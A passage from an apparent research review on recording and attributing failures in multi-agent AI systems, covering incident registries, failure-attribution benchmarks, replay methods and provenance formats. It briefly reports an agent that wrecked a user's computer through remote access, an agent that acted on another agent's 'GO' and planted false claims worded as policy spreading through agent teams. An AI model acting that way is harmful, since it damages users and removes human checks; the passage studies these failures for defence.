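Each record also gets labels from a list of ten risks to AI agents by OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. The label ASI08, "Cascading Failures", applies when a fault spreads beyond its origin "across agents, sessions, workflows, or a fleet". Adversa AI's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* quotes OWASP as saying that the label concerns how faults spread and grow "rather than their origin".

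Incidents that fit ASI08 can need different fixes, as two invented cases show. In one company, an agent that summarises emails makes up a delivery date, and a scheduling agent books trucks for it. That company needs to check what its agents pass to each other. In another, an agent saves a customer's old address in its memory and uses it in every later session, so the company needs a way to correct the agent's memory. Both cases fit ASI08 because the first fault spread across agents and the second across sessions.

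Further labels can help. The case of the old address might also get OWASP's label for corrupted memory. But the labels are ordered by importance, not time, so a reader still couldn't tell whether the memory had passed the fault on or only received it. The clinic's overdose would be harder to label because neither supplier's change was harmful alone, so an annotator would first have to decide which change was the "fault" that spread.

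Kumar and colleagues chart how many records carry each OWASP label, but they warn against using the counts to estimate how common a mechanism is. They had good reason to. Of the 487 records, 451 are within the scope of OWASP's list, and these carry 964 labels, or 2.14 each on average. For 175 of them, software rules supplied all the labels, using the record's other fields and sometimes its title or notes. The records are also far from a random sample:

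| How the event became public | Records | With harm to a real party |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in actual use, as an attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Reported by the finder as a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstrated by researchers | 86 | 3 |

The last two rows make up 59% of the registry but include only five cases of real harm. Adding a few hundred more vulnerability reports would lower the share of records with harm and make agents look much safer. A single publisher can also have a large effect. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, one security researcher's website was the first source for 75, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding those 75 raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%.

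Many of the fields that would help explain a failure are empty. Which tools the agent could use is unknown in all 487 records. In 390 of them (80%), the sources don't report how the safeguards performed. In 113, the broad category for what started the event is "other", although the record keeps its original, more detailed wording. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the registry's website, describes AIR as recording what an agent "could touch" and whether a safeguard held. The schema has fields for this information, but the public sources rarely supply it. Improving the schema will not improve the records much if editors still have to rely on public accounts.

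The quality of the existing labels is also uncertain. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person then reviewed every record while seeing those labels. This review can catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure whether two people would independently choose the same label. Kumar and colleagues report no agreement score.

Kumar and colleagues also declare a conflict of interest, because their employer, Anaconda, sells products that secure AI agents. Anaconda (2026) announced in August that it had acquired the security company Enkrypt AI. Such a company benefits when agents look dangerous. Kumar and colleagues do separate real harm from demonstrations, which makes the totals less alarming, and they publish their rules and data so that others can check them. But their planned process for handling corrections independently of Anaconda wasn't yet running when they froze the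 data.

### Traces of agents that work together

Researchers who run agents themselves can avoid some of these gaps, because they keep a trace of each run. The best-known collection of such traces is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, by Cemri and colleagues (2025). As Paul and Nandy summarise it, MAST draws on over 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks for building teams of agents, and it has 14 failure types, with a kappa of 0.88 for agreement between annotators. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) adds that experts developed the types by reading traces and that a language model then labelled traces at scale. Strong agreement between the human annotators doesn't guarantee that the model labelled the remaining traces equally well.

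*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an analysis of over 200 traces. Problems with specification, such as ambiguous instructions or badly defined roles, account for 41.77%, "inter-agent misalignment" for 36.94% and poor checking of results for 21.30%. The middle figure looks like a share of failures between components, but the category is broader than its name. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST's labels to its own agents' runs and breaks the category down:

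| Type within "inter-agent misalignment" | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent's actions contradict its reasoning | 13.2% |
| It drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| It doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| It restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| It ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| It withholds information | 0.8% |

These add up to 32.3%, but the largest type can occur inside a single agent. Only the last two, 2.7% together, clearly require a failure between agents. The split may be quite different in MAST's own traces, which come from teams of agents. Still, anyone using the 36.94% as evidence about interactions should first check which types it includes.

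MAST better supports the more modest claim that better models alone won't remove all 14 types of failure, because the way a team of agents is organised also matters. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) attributes this conclusion to Cemri and colleagues. It is a reason to record how the agents were connected, even if nobody knows how often the connections cause failures.

Finding rare types of failure takes a very large collection. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types and tests how many types turn up in smaller random samples. Fifty runs were enough to find 81% of the types, but finding 99% took 2,000. Poor sharing of information and misread tool output were among the last to appear. A type of failure that occurs in one incident out of a thousand has only a 14% chance of appearing in a collection of 150 incidents,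 such as Paul and Nandy's.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that each system needs its own failure categories, because a general list can't reflect its tools, roles and subject matter. That would make it even harder to add up counts from different systems. The paper's method derives detailed categories from each system's traces but keeps a few broad dimensions fixed so that systems remain comparable. Counts across many companies would probably have to use the broad dimensions, such as whether a failure needed more than one component.

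### Incidents inside cloud services

The lowest figure, about 13%, comes from Microsoft's internal records. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the database where the company's engineers log incidents, collecting hundreds of thousands related to generative AI from June 2020 to February 2024. To study causes, they selected high-severity incidents with a detailed root cause and no sign of a false alarm. Under company policy, they publish percentages rather than exact numbers.

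Infrastructure failures, such as worn-out chips or broken storage, caused 27.2% of these incidents. Configuration caused 24.5%, bugs in code 21.5%, incorrect use by customers 14.1% and operators' errors 12.7%. Two of the subcategories, which together make up the 13%, concern connections between components. In 6.3% of incidents, the code of several components contributed to a bug, and engineers had to change more than one service to fix it. In another 6.4%, a configuration update typically made one component incompatible with others.

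The true share could well be higher. When an incident fitted several categories, the team assigned it to the most prominent one. In one incident, a file-upload service failed to reject a badly formatted dataset and passed it to the services behind it, where it caused a failure. Chen and colleagues class this as a bug in checking data, although it involves two components as much as the clinic's missing unit does. The labels may also be less reliable than their kappa of 0.93 for root causes suggests, because the team labelled the incidents in several rounds and kept the round with the best agreement.

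The study is better evidence about diagnosis. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of service. Engineers had to pass 14.3% of the human-reported generative-AI incidents to another team. Generative-AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to resolve as others. Engineers often stopped the symptom without repairing the cause. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the incidents, but code changes resolved only 7.6%.

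Paul and Nandy report that a smaller study of cloud failures, by Ranganathan and colleagues (2025), analysed 156 severe incidents in services that run AI models and traced 60% to the inference engine, the software that produces a model's output. The two teams based their categories on different parts of the system, so a timeout in an inference engine could count as infrastructure, configuration or code in the Microsoft study, depending on its cause.

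### What the public record shows about detection

News-based records contain even less information. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) started with 1,365 records from AIID. It kept the 480 from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after deployment, excluding scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. Software then searched the reports for keywords that might show compliance with nine provisions of the EU's AI Act, its data-protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST.

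In 77.1% of the incidents, the search found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a product goes on sale. Mumtaz and colleagues count these as non-compliant but warn that missing public evidence may only reflect poor reporting. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, so the label can't mean that anyone broke it in earlier incidents.

They also report that 87.5% of incidents detected by internal monitoring complied at least partly with the monitoring provision, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Some of this gap follows from the method, because internal detection was one of the things they counted towards compliance with that provision.

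None of their codes concerns components, but they suggest that the results fit Cobbe, Veale and Singh's argument about failures of coordination between organisations. Their evidence is that 9.8% of incidents failed to comply with at least two of the three frameworks. But a single company with a single model could also fail to comply with two or more frameworks.

Organisations' own monitoring uncovered only 24 of the 480 AIID incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. At Microsoft, automated monitors detected about 62% of incidents. The two collections contain very different events, but AIID will miss most problems that a company detects and fixes quietly, so a public database is a poor place to count failures between components.

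### Why none of these counts gives a rate

How often failures cross components can mean either the share of failures that involve more than one component or the rate at which such failures happen, for example per million requests. Estimating the share requires a fair sample of failures, and estimating the rate also requires a count of how much people use the systems.

Selective publication could greatly distort the share in either direction. If failures across components were five times as likely as other failures to be included in a collection like Paul and Nandy's, an observed 34% would correspond to a true share of about 9%. If they were one-fifth as likely to be included, the true share would be about 72%.

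Frequency is harder to estimate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that the number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how likely people are to report it. If the number of records doubles, any of the three may have doubled. For most kinds of AI harm, figures on use either don't exist or aren't public.

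Their own case study also shows that the size of an increase depends on whether one counts entries or conversations. They searched AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries covered two conversations and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The increase was sixfold in entries and at least five thousandfold in estimated conversations, but an analyst using either count could not tell from the database whether chatbots had become more dangerous.

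Self-driving cars are the main exception, because California requires companies to report incidents, and researchers can compare the reports with the distance driven. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues used these reports to test what AIID alone can show. They divided the history of self-driving incidents into phases twice, once using AIID's entries and once using the mandatory data. Agreement between the two was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.062). If news-based records can't reproduce the trend for cars, whose crashes happen in public, they are unlikely to do so for faults between a retrieval store and a model.

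A usable estimate would have to start with a precise question. Mengesha and colleagues suggest the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the period. Here the question could be "Among requests to customer-service assistants that use at least one outside component, how many per quarter produce a harmful error that required more than one component?"

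To estimate how often failures cross components, a regulator or research group could randomly select companies from a register of those that run AI assistants, then randomly select requests from each company's logs. Sampling requests rather than reported incidents would capture silent failures, which produce no report. For each harmful error, investigators would need the trace and the component versions. They could then rerun the request, changing one component at a time, to test whether the error depended on more than one component.

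If the true share is near 34%, a sample of about 345 failures would estimate it to within five percentage points (1.96² × 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 345). To find that many, investigators would have to check about 34,500 requests if one in a hundred produced a harmful error. They would need more if failures at the same company tended to resemble each other, and many more if harmful errors were rarer.

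A coalition of over 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, wants participating companies to disclose certain mishaps with AI agents and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). If members reported every qualifying event, the measured share of failures that cross components would depend much less on which stories somebody chose to publish. Calculating how often these failures occur would also require members to count how often their agents run. That rate would still describe only companies that had agreed to take part, and those may well be the more careful ones.

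## Experiments on finding the cause of a multi-component failure

Companies that kept such records would still have to find the causes of failures in them, which is hard even in a laboratory. Researchers call this task failure attribution. An analyst, usually another AI model, receives the trace of a failed run by a team of AI agents and has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the step that made the run fail. The researchers can check the analyst's answer because they inserted the error themselves or had experts study the run. They can also hide parts of the trace to measure how much each part helps the analyst.

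### An invented example: the parking permit

In this invented example, a city uses four agents to answer questions about parking permits. A resident with an electric car asks what a permit costs. The council has just cut the price for electric cars from €120 to €60, but the agents quote the old price.

| Step | Agent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader | The resident's email | "Electric car, zone B, one year" |
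| 2 | Price finder | Output of step 1; last year's price list | "Zone B: €120 a year" |
| 3 | Calculator | Outputs of steps 1 and 2 | "€120" |
| 4 | Writer | Output of step 3 | "Your permit will cost €120." |

The resident sees the error at step 4. An analyst who sees only the reply can't rule out any of the agents. For instance, the reader may have missed that the car is electric, or the calculator may have ignored a discount. Checking the outputs in order narrows this down, because the reader got the car right and the wrong price first appears at step 2.

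The outputs don't show why the price finder gave that price, though. The input column shows that it had only last year's list, so the city needs to update the document store. A better price finder might have noticed the list's date, but it couldn't have found the new price there. If the price finder had been given the current list and missed the discount, the city should repair the agent instead.

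### Who&When and its successors

The best-known test of failure attribution is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. According to *DeFA* (2026), which proposes a newer attribution method, Who&When contains 184 failures. Some come from agent teams assembled by software, and others from teams designed by people. For each failure, annotators marked one responsible agent and one decisive step.

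Language models identified the agent responsible for a failure much more often than the step where the error occurred. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Who&When results of 51.1% to 54.3% for the agent and 12.5% to 13.5% for the step. The agent figure is less impressive than it looks because most of the teams are small. *POIROT* (2026) uses 121 of the cases, of which 23 have two agents, 89 have three and 9 have four. Random guessing would identify the right agent in about 36% of these cases.

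Later methods have improved on this, but their scores are hard to rank because the papers use different cases and models. *AgenTracer* reports that reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate at the task. Its small, specially trained model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Those two models date from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do.

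Who&When's answers also depend on annotators' judgement. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Who&When Pro* by starting from successful runs. They replay the beginning of a run exactly, insert one error and let the run fail, so they know which step introduced the error. They have made 12,326 failures this way.

Errors inserted to build a benchmark may leave cues that make them easy to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such cues in Who&When Pro, and other kinds of weaknesses in two more benchmarks. On all three, a predictor that never checked one step against another could match or beat GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested an even simpler rule of always naming the last step as the cause. The rule was right 67% to 96% of the time on the parts of benchmarks where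 agents mostly failed by leaving something out. Its accuracy fell to near chance on failures whose decisive step the researchers could verify by running the system again. A high score may therefore reflect where errors tend to occur in a benchmark rather than an ability to trace an error from one agent to the next.

### Full and partial logs

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, to test how much the missing inputs matter. They ran three agent systems on web research, general questions and programming tasks, and collected 220 failures. For each step, they recorded which agent acted, everything it received, what it produced and any exchange with outside tools. They also kept metadata, such as the agents' settings and the system's design.

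They then gave an AI analyst the full trace or a reduced version:

| What the analyst could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Without inputs or metadata, the analyst still named the right agent in over half the cases, but it found the right step only about half as often as before. This makes sense because an agent's role and output often suggest that it went wrong, but finding the step where it went wrong requires knowing what the agent had been told at each point. Chen and colleagues also reviewed Who&When's 184 failures and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the outputs alone.

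Early errors were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists, the analyst identified 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those that occurred in the first third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later, as with the parking price.

Even with a full trace, the analyst was wrong about the step 70% of the time. The models in the study included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and stronger ones would probably do better. But people also found the task difficult, and didn't always agree even with a complete log. When experts first labelled the failures independently, their agreement was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, on a scale similar to kappa.

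Traces can also show what could have stopped an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, read 95 failed runs in full, noting where the error entered, what carried it forward and which control could have caught it. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error while there was still time to correct it, but the agents ignored the contradiction in 88% of these cases. So in roughly 63% of the failed runs, the system had the information it needed to notice the problem but didn't use it. A record of the final output would not show this, and a developer relying on that record might add another source of information when the system needed a better check.

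### Running it again with one step changed

By reading a log, an analyst can identify a step that may have caused the failure. To test whether it did, the analyst can restore the system to its state just before that step, change the step and let the agents continue. If the run now succeeds, the step made a difference.

On TraceElephant, adding such replays raised accuracy in identifying the step at fault from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more failures out of 220, but hardly changed accuracy in identifying the agent. *Verifying the Verifiers* compared three levels of access on software-engineering tasks: reading the text, exploring the files, and running code in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment). Its best result used the sandbox, but the benefit of running code varied by model. These gains are small compared with the accuracy lost in TraceElephant when inputs were missing, so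 for a team that can make only one improvement, saving the inputs is probably the better choice.

Replay is more valuable as a check on an explanation. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use it that way in a simulated back office for an online shop. An AI model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action, and the original agent carries on from there. Since an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck, Canale and Soulis also replay the original action from the same point, as a placebo. The score, called causal repair, is:

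causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

The researchers run each version five times. The placebo, which restarts at a random step and changes nothing, led to success 27.7% of the time. So if an investigator applies a fix, reruns a failed request once and sees it succeed, the success may be due to chance.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score of 13 models, 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures, but the differences between the models were too small to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. If a company used such a model to fill in the cause of an incident, a second run might give a different answer.

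A successful repair doesn't identify where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount would work. In one of their actual runs, the agent's email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, which raised the success rate by 60 to 80 points. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised it by 60 points.

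The city could likewise correct the parking reply at step 4 by changing the price to €60. The resident would get the right answer, but the next owner of an electric car would get the wrong one. Canale and Soulis accept this limit and write that a study of why agents fail also needs labels for the cause.

### How far one error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single error through teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the false claim by the end, even though some teams included a reviewer.

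How far the error spread depended heavily on where it entered. In two frameworks where a central agent hands out work to the others, an error planted in the central agent spread completely. When the error started with an ordinary worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. An incident record that only listed the agents would be the same whether the error started with the central agent or a worker.

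The wording of a false claim also affected whether it reached the final result. A bluntly inserted claim usually did not. When Xie and colleagues presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it reached the result in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. To explain such a failure, an investigator would need the message itself, because a record that one agent had messaged another would omit the wording that made it persuasive.

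Xie and colleagues also built a defence that tracks where claims come from. It splits each message into single statements, compares them with statements it has already confirmed, and records which statements depend on which. It blocks contradictions and returns them to the agent for correction. With the defence in its fastest mode, the final result was free of the error in 89% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only checked their own messages. Paul and Nandy cite this as a rise in defensive success from 0.32 to 0.89.

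The rise is weaker evidence for better records than it seems. When Xie and colleagues kept the tracking but switched off the blocking, only 3.1% of runs ended without the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Tracking where a claim came from did almost nothing to contain it unless the system could also act on that information. The 32% is much higher than these figures because it includes bluntly worded errors, which agents mostly ignored anyway. Self-checking stopped fewer than 20% of the disguised errors.

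The same method can also work on old logs, which is more relevant to an incident investigation. An auditor could use it to find the agent that introduced a false claim and trace how the claim spread from there. But Xie and colleagues evaluated the defence only on live runs, so they don't show how often an auditor would find the right agent.

*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes a similar experiment on chains of two to seven agents. It classifies each agent's response to a false claim as correcting, keeping, weakening or amplifying it. Those categories would suit an incident log because they describe a change between two steps without requiring anyone to assign blame.

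### When there is no single decisive step

All this work on finding the decisive step assumes that there is one. Most benchmarks ensure this by how they define the step, and their definitions differ. *ReCast* (2026) looks for steps whose correction would have made the run succeed, and calls the earliest the unique root cause. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and consider whose job it was to catch an error.

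Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5 and a verifier wrongly approves it at step 7. Step 5 is the root cause by ReCast's definition, because correcting it would have saved the run, but TraceElephant's definition makes it step 7, because the run could still have recovered until then. Two analysts using these definitions would name different causes even if they had the same complete log and agreed on every event in it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explicitly settles such disagreements with preset rules about responsibility, which favour the step that introduced the error. This convention is reasonable, but more evidence couldn't show it to be true or false.

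The problem is worse when two steps cause the harm jointly. The clinic's overdose needed both the store's switch to pounds and the summariser's dropped unit. The table compares it with a variant in which either change would have been enough, and gives the excess dose in milligrams:

| Changes in place | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Store only | 0 | 840 |
| Summariser only | 0 | 840 |
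| Both | 840 | 840 |

An investigator who starts from the overdose and undoes one change at a time will find two decisive steps in the first case. In the second case, they will find none, because the remaining change still causes the overdose. Neither result fits a form with space for only one root cause.

To tell the cases apart, the investigator must combine all four rows. The interaction between the changes is the dose with both, minus the doses with each alone, plus the dose with neither. This gives 840 when both changes are needed and 840 − 840 − 840 + 0 = −840 when either is enough. A positive result means the changes do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative result means their effects partly duplicate each other.

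*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies a related method to agents. The method reruns a step many times, measures how the outcomes shift and uses Shapley values to handle steps that interact. A Shapley value is a step's average contribution to the harm over every possible order of adding the steps. In the overdose, each change gets 420 milligrams in both columns, so the shares alone don't show how the columns differ, and an investigator should report the interaction too. Shah tested the method on artificial cases with known answers. Ten suspect steps have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, so testing each one five times takes 5,120 runs. Sampling some of the combinations takes fewer runs but gives only an estimate.

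Someone who has to repair a system may still prefer to be given a single cause. The clinic can stop the overdoses by fixing the summariser, and a list of joint causes could delay that fix. But a form can record where the company made its repair without calling that place the root cause.

Some researchers no longer look for a single cause of each failure. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work that accepts several defensible attributions for one failure, and *DeFA* notes that some cases in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. In two of *POIROT*'s three test settings, several components can be at fault, and an analyst gets credit only for naming exactly the right set. This work suggests that the "root cause" field in an incident record should accept several entries, and that whoever fills it in should state their rule for choosing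 them. Otherwise, two databases could list different causes for the same event and both be correct under their own rules.

### What an outside reporter would have

Apart from Who&When Pro, these collections are small. With 220 failures, an accuracy of 30% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. In *ReplayRCA*, one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The tasks are also more clear-cut than most incidents, because a question has a right answer and a program either passes its tests or doesn't. When Chen and colleagues withheld the right answer from the analyst, accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. A person harmed by a real system may know that something went wrong without knowing what the system should have done.

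Replay is often impossible after a real incident. Canale and Soulis can restore their simulated shop exactly, and before they change anything, they check that the replay reproduces every recorded observation. To do the same, a real company would need the old versions of its components and the old contents of its databases, and its suppliers would need the old versions and data for their own systems.

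The logs differ even more. Even the least detailed version of TraceElephant's traces gave the analyst every agent's output in order, whereas a journalist usually has only the last output. If losing the inputs and metadata nearly halves the chance of finding the right step, losing the earlier outputs as well should lower it further, although Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

Chen and colleagues could also record everything from one place, because their software intercepted every call to a language model. A chain of several companies may have no such place. The clinic could log what it received from the summariser, but only the summariser's supplier could log the input.

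*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) instead builds traceability into the way agents generate text, so that an auditor can recover which agent contributed what even when the logs are missing or too shallow. In the parking example, an auditor could trace the reply back to the price finder, but would still need the price finder's input to learn that it had been reading last year's list.

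## What a richer incident record would contain

To explain the wrong parking price, an investigator would need to know what the price finder read (data flow), whether any later step should have checked the price (control flow), and which document store supplied the list and who kept it up to date (mechanism identity). No published incident schema appears to record all three. The record described here therefore combines parts of separate proposals, and nobody has tested the combination on real incidents.

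### The closest existing formats

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a proposal from the insurance field, suggests a table for coding public reports of AI incidents, with one row for each way a loss could happen. One column lists which layers of the system were involved, such as the prompt, retrieval, memory, tools and workflow. An analyst could enter "retrieval" and "model" for the clinic's overdose, but the table has no column for the order of the steps, the versions of the components or what passed between them.

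*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with a format that records the data each task used and produced, the model calls behind each decision, and the model's name, provider and settings. The researchers designed it for scientific work and tried it on a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where a printer builds metal parts layer by layer. A simulation scores the options for the next layer, and an AI agent uses a language model to choose one. Each choice influences the next, so one mistake could affect many later layers. Engineers can use the format to look up which data led to a choice and which later results depended on it.

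But PROV-AGENT describes how a workflow ran, with no fields for harm or the people affected. The evaluation is also preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. Souza and colleagues demonstrated some queries but did not measure whether engineers found faults faster.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what AI agents do and lists a common trace format as an open problem. The review collected these works by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed a suitable format.

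### Data flow

Provenance is a record of where something came from. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) applies the idea to automated decisions. The records would cover the data and components that led to a decision, the organisations involved, and what the decision later affected.

In an incident record, the basic entry would be one transfer of data, with these fields:

- the sender and the receiver;
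- what passed between them, or a pointer to a stored copy;
- how the data changed on the way;
- the time;
- the organisation responsible at each end.

These fields help an investigator find where the wrong information entered the system and where else it went. In the parking case, an investigator can trace the reply back to last year's price list, then trace the list forward to every other resident who got an old price, so the city could write to them. A report about one resident's complaint would probably omit the other residents.

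An existing standard, W3C PROV, could carry most of this. It comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, which also sets standards for web pages. Singh and colleagues recommend a common format so that organisations can read each other's records, and they point to PROV because people can extend it. As Souza and colleagues explain, PROV has three core classes, which its relations connect:

| PROV term | Meaning | In the parking case |
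|---|---|---|
| Entity | A piece of data | Last year's price list; the quote "€120 a year" |
| Activity | A process | Looking up the price |
| Agent | Whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity | The price finder |
| "used" | Connects an activity to its input | From the lookup to the price list |
| "wasGeneratedBy" | Connects an output to the activity that produced it | From the quote to the lookup |
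| "wasAssociatedWith" | Connects an activity to the agent responsible | From the lookup to the price finder |

In PROV, an "agent" can be a person, an organisation or software. The data relations in the table point from a result back to its source, which suits an investigator who starts with the harm.

PROV is a general standard, so it doesn't list the ways an AI component can change data. Neumann and Singh's five types of transformation could serve as labels, but two people might label the same change differently. For example, when the clinic's summariser dropped the unit, it removed information and also changed the format. The record would still need a short description, such as "unit removed".

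A data-flow record should also distinguish what influenced an answer from what supported it. Wang and colleagues make this distinction, noting that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Last year's price list led the price finder to its answer, but it wasn't evidence of this year's price. A trace can show that the price finder read the list, but someone who knows when the council changed the price has to judge whether the list supported the answer, so the record should keep that judgement in a separate field.

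How a company captures data affects what an investigator can find later. Singh and colleagues describe two methods. With *disclosed* provenance, developers write code that records what they consider important. With *observed* provenance, the underlying platform, such as an operating system, records what passes between programs, regardless of the developers' choices. A developer who considers units unimportant might log only the number 154, but an observed record could contain the full message. However, observed records can become extremely large and complicated, and each covers only one operating environment. Singh and colleagues expect most organisations to need both methods.

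### Control flow

A list of transfers doesn't explain why a component ran. In one incident that Paul and Nandy collected, a tool returned a badly formatted message. The system kept retrying and getting bad messages, which cost $2,400 over a weekend. The data-flow record would contain the same kind of message many times. To prevent a repeat, an engineer also needs to know that the software didn't wait longer after each failure, and that its list of errors not to retry omitted this one.

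A control-flow record would have a row for each step, with these fields:

- the step's position, and which step or event started it;
- the condition that the software checked, and the result;
- the branch it took;
- the attempt number, if the step was a retry;
- any approval, including who gave it and what they had seen;
- any check that should have run but didn't.

These fields help investigators work out why a step ran and what could have stopped it. The approval field should also record whether a person gave the approval. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent that had paused went ahead after another agent posted "GO". If the record contained only "approval received", a reader would probably assume a human had agreed.

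Companies already record much of this to find faults in ordinary software, often with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through many programs. Wang and colleagues cite it as one of the models for their framework. An OpenTelemetry trace consists of *spans*, each of which records one operation, with its name, its start and end times, and usually a pointer to the operation that called it. Developers can attach other details, such as a score or a threshold. If a program tries something three times and its developers record each attempt, the trace contains three spans.

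The workplace chatbot example from the opening shows what a trace would need to include. In this version, the company requires a human check before a report, but only during office hours. The times and scores are invented.

| Step | Started by | Start time | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive message | Employee | 21:40:00 | None | Message accepted |
| 2. Classify message | Step 1 | 21:40:01 | Runs on every message | Crisis score of 0.71 |
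| 3. Open crisis path | Step 2 | 21:40:02 | Score of at least 0.70 | Path opened |
| 4. Human check | – | – | Office hours only | Skipped |
| 5. File report | Step 3 | 21:40:03 | Crisis path open | Report filed |

The employee's score was just above the threshold, and nobody was at work to check it. Knowing this, the company could raise the threshold or hold reports until the morning. A record that contained only "classifier, then report" would leave out the details that led to both ideas.

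An ordinary trace would probably omit step 4, because a check that never starts has no span. It might also omit the conditions, since OpenTelemetry doesn't require developers to record why a program took one branch rather than another. A company that wanted its traces to be useful after an incident would have to add both.

PROV can represent some control flow too. Its "wasInformedBy" relation connects two activities when one uses something the other produced, and Souza and colleagues use it to connect an agent's tools to the model calls behind them. But the relation can't record the rule "at least 0.70". A record could use PROV for the data and OpenTelemetry for the steps, if both used the same number for each step.

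### Mechanism identity

After finding the step that needs to change, an investigator has to identify exactly what ran there and who can change it. A record would need the following for each component:

- its name, supplier and exact version;
- its configuration, such as the system prompt, thresholds and other settings;
- the organisation that operated it;
- its permissions, meaning the data it could read and the actions it could take;
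- the date of the last change, and who made it.

A model's configuration can matter as much as its version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an incident involving Grok in May 2025, two months before its antisemitic posts. Someone had changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political topic, and Grok began to mention an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A record with only the model's version wouldn't show the change to the system prompt.

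Permissions help explain why a mistake did so much damage. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the computer stopped working. A more careful model might have avoided this, but narrower access would also have prevented it.

A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the packages in a software product and their versions, could supply some of these details. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe both software and AI components. If the suppliers of the twelve clinics' products had published such lists, a regulator could have searched them for the faulty summariser.

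However, a bill of materials usually describes a product at the time of its release. The supplier of an online service can change the service afterwards without the customer releasing anything, as both of the clinic's suppliers did. A bill of materials also doesn't show which components the software used for a particular request, or what they were allowed to do. The incident record should therefore contain the versions in use when the harm occurred and refer to the bill of materials for the rest.

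Even a good format won't help if nobody fills in the model and tool versions. PROV-AGENT can store them, but its first implementation recorded only an ID and a name for each agent.

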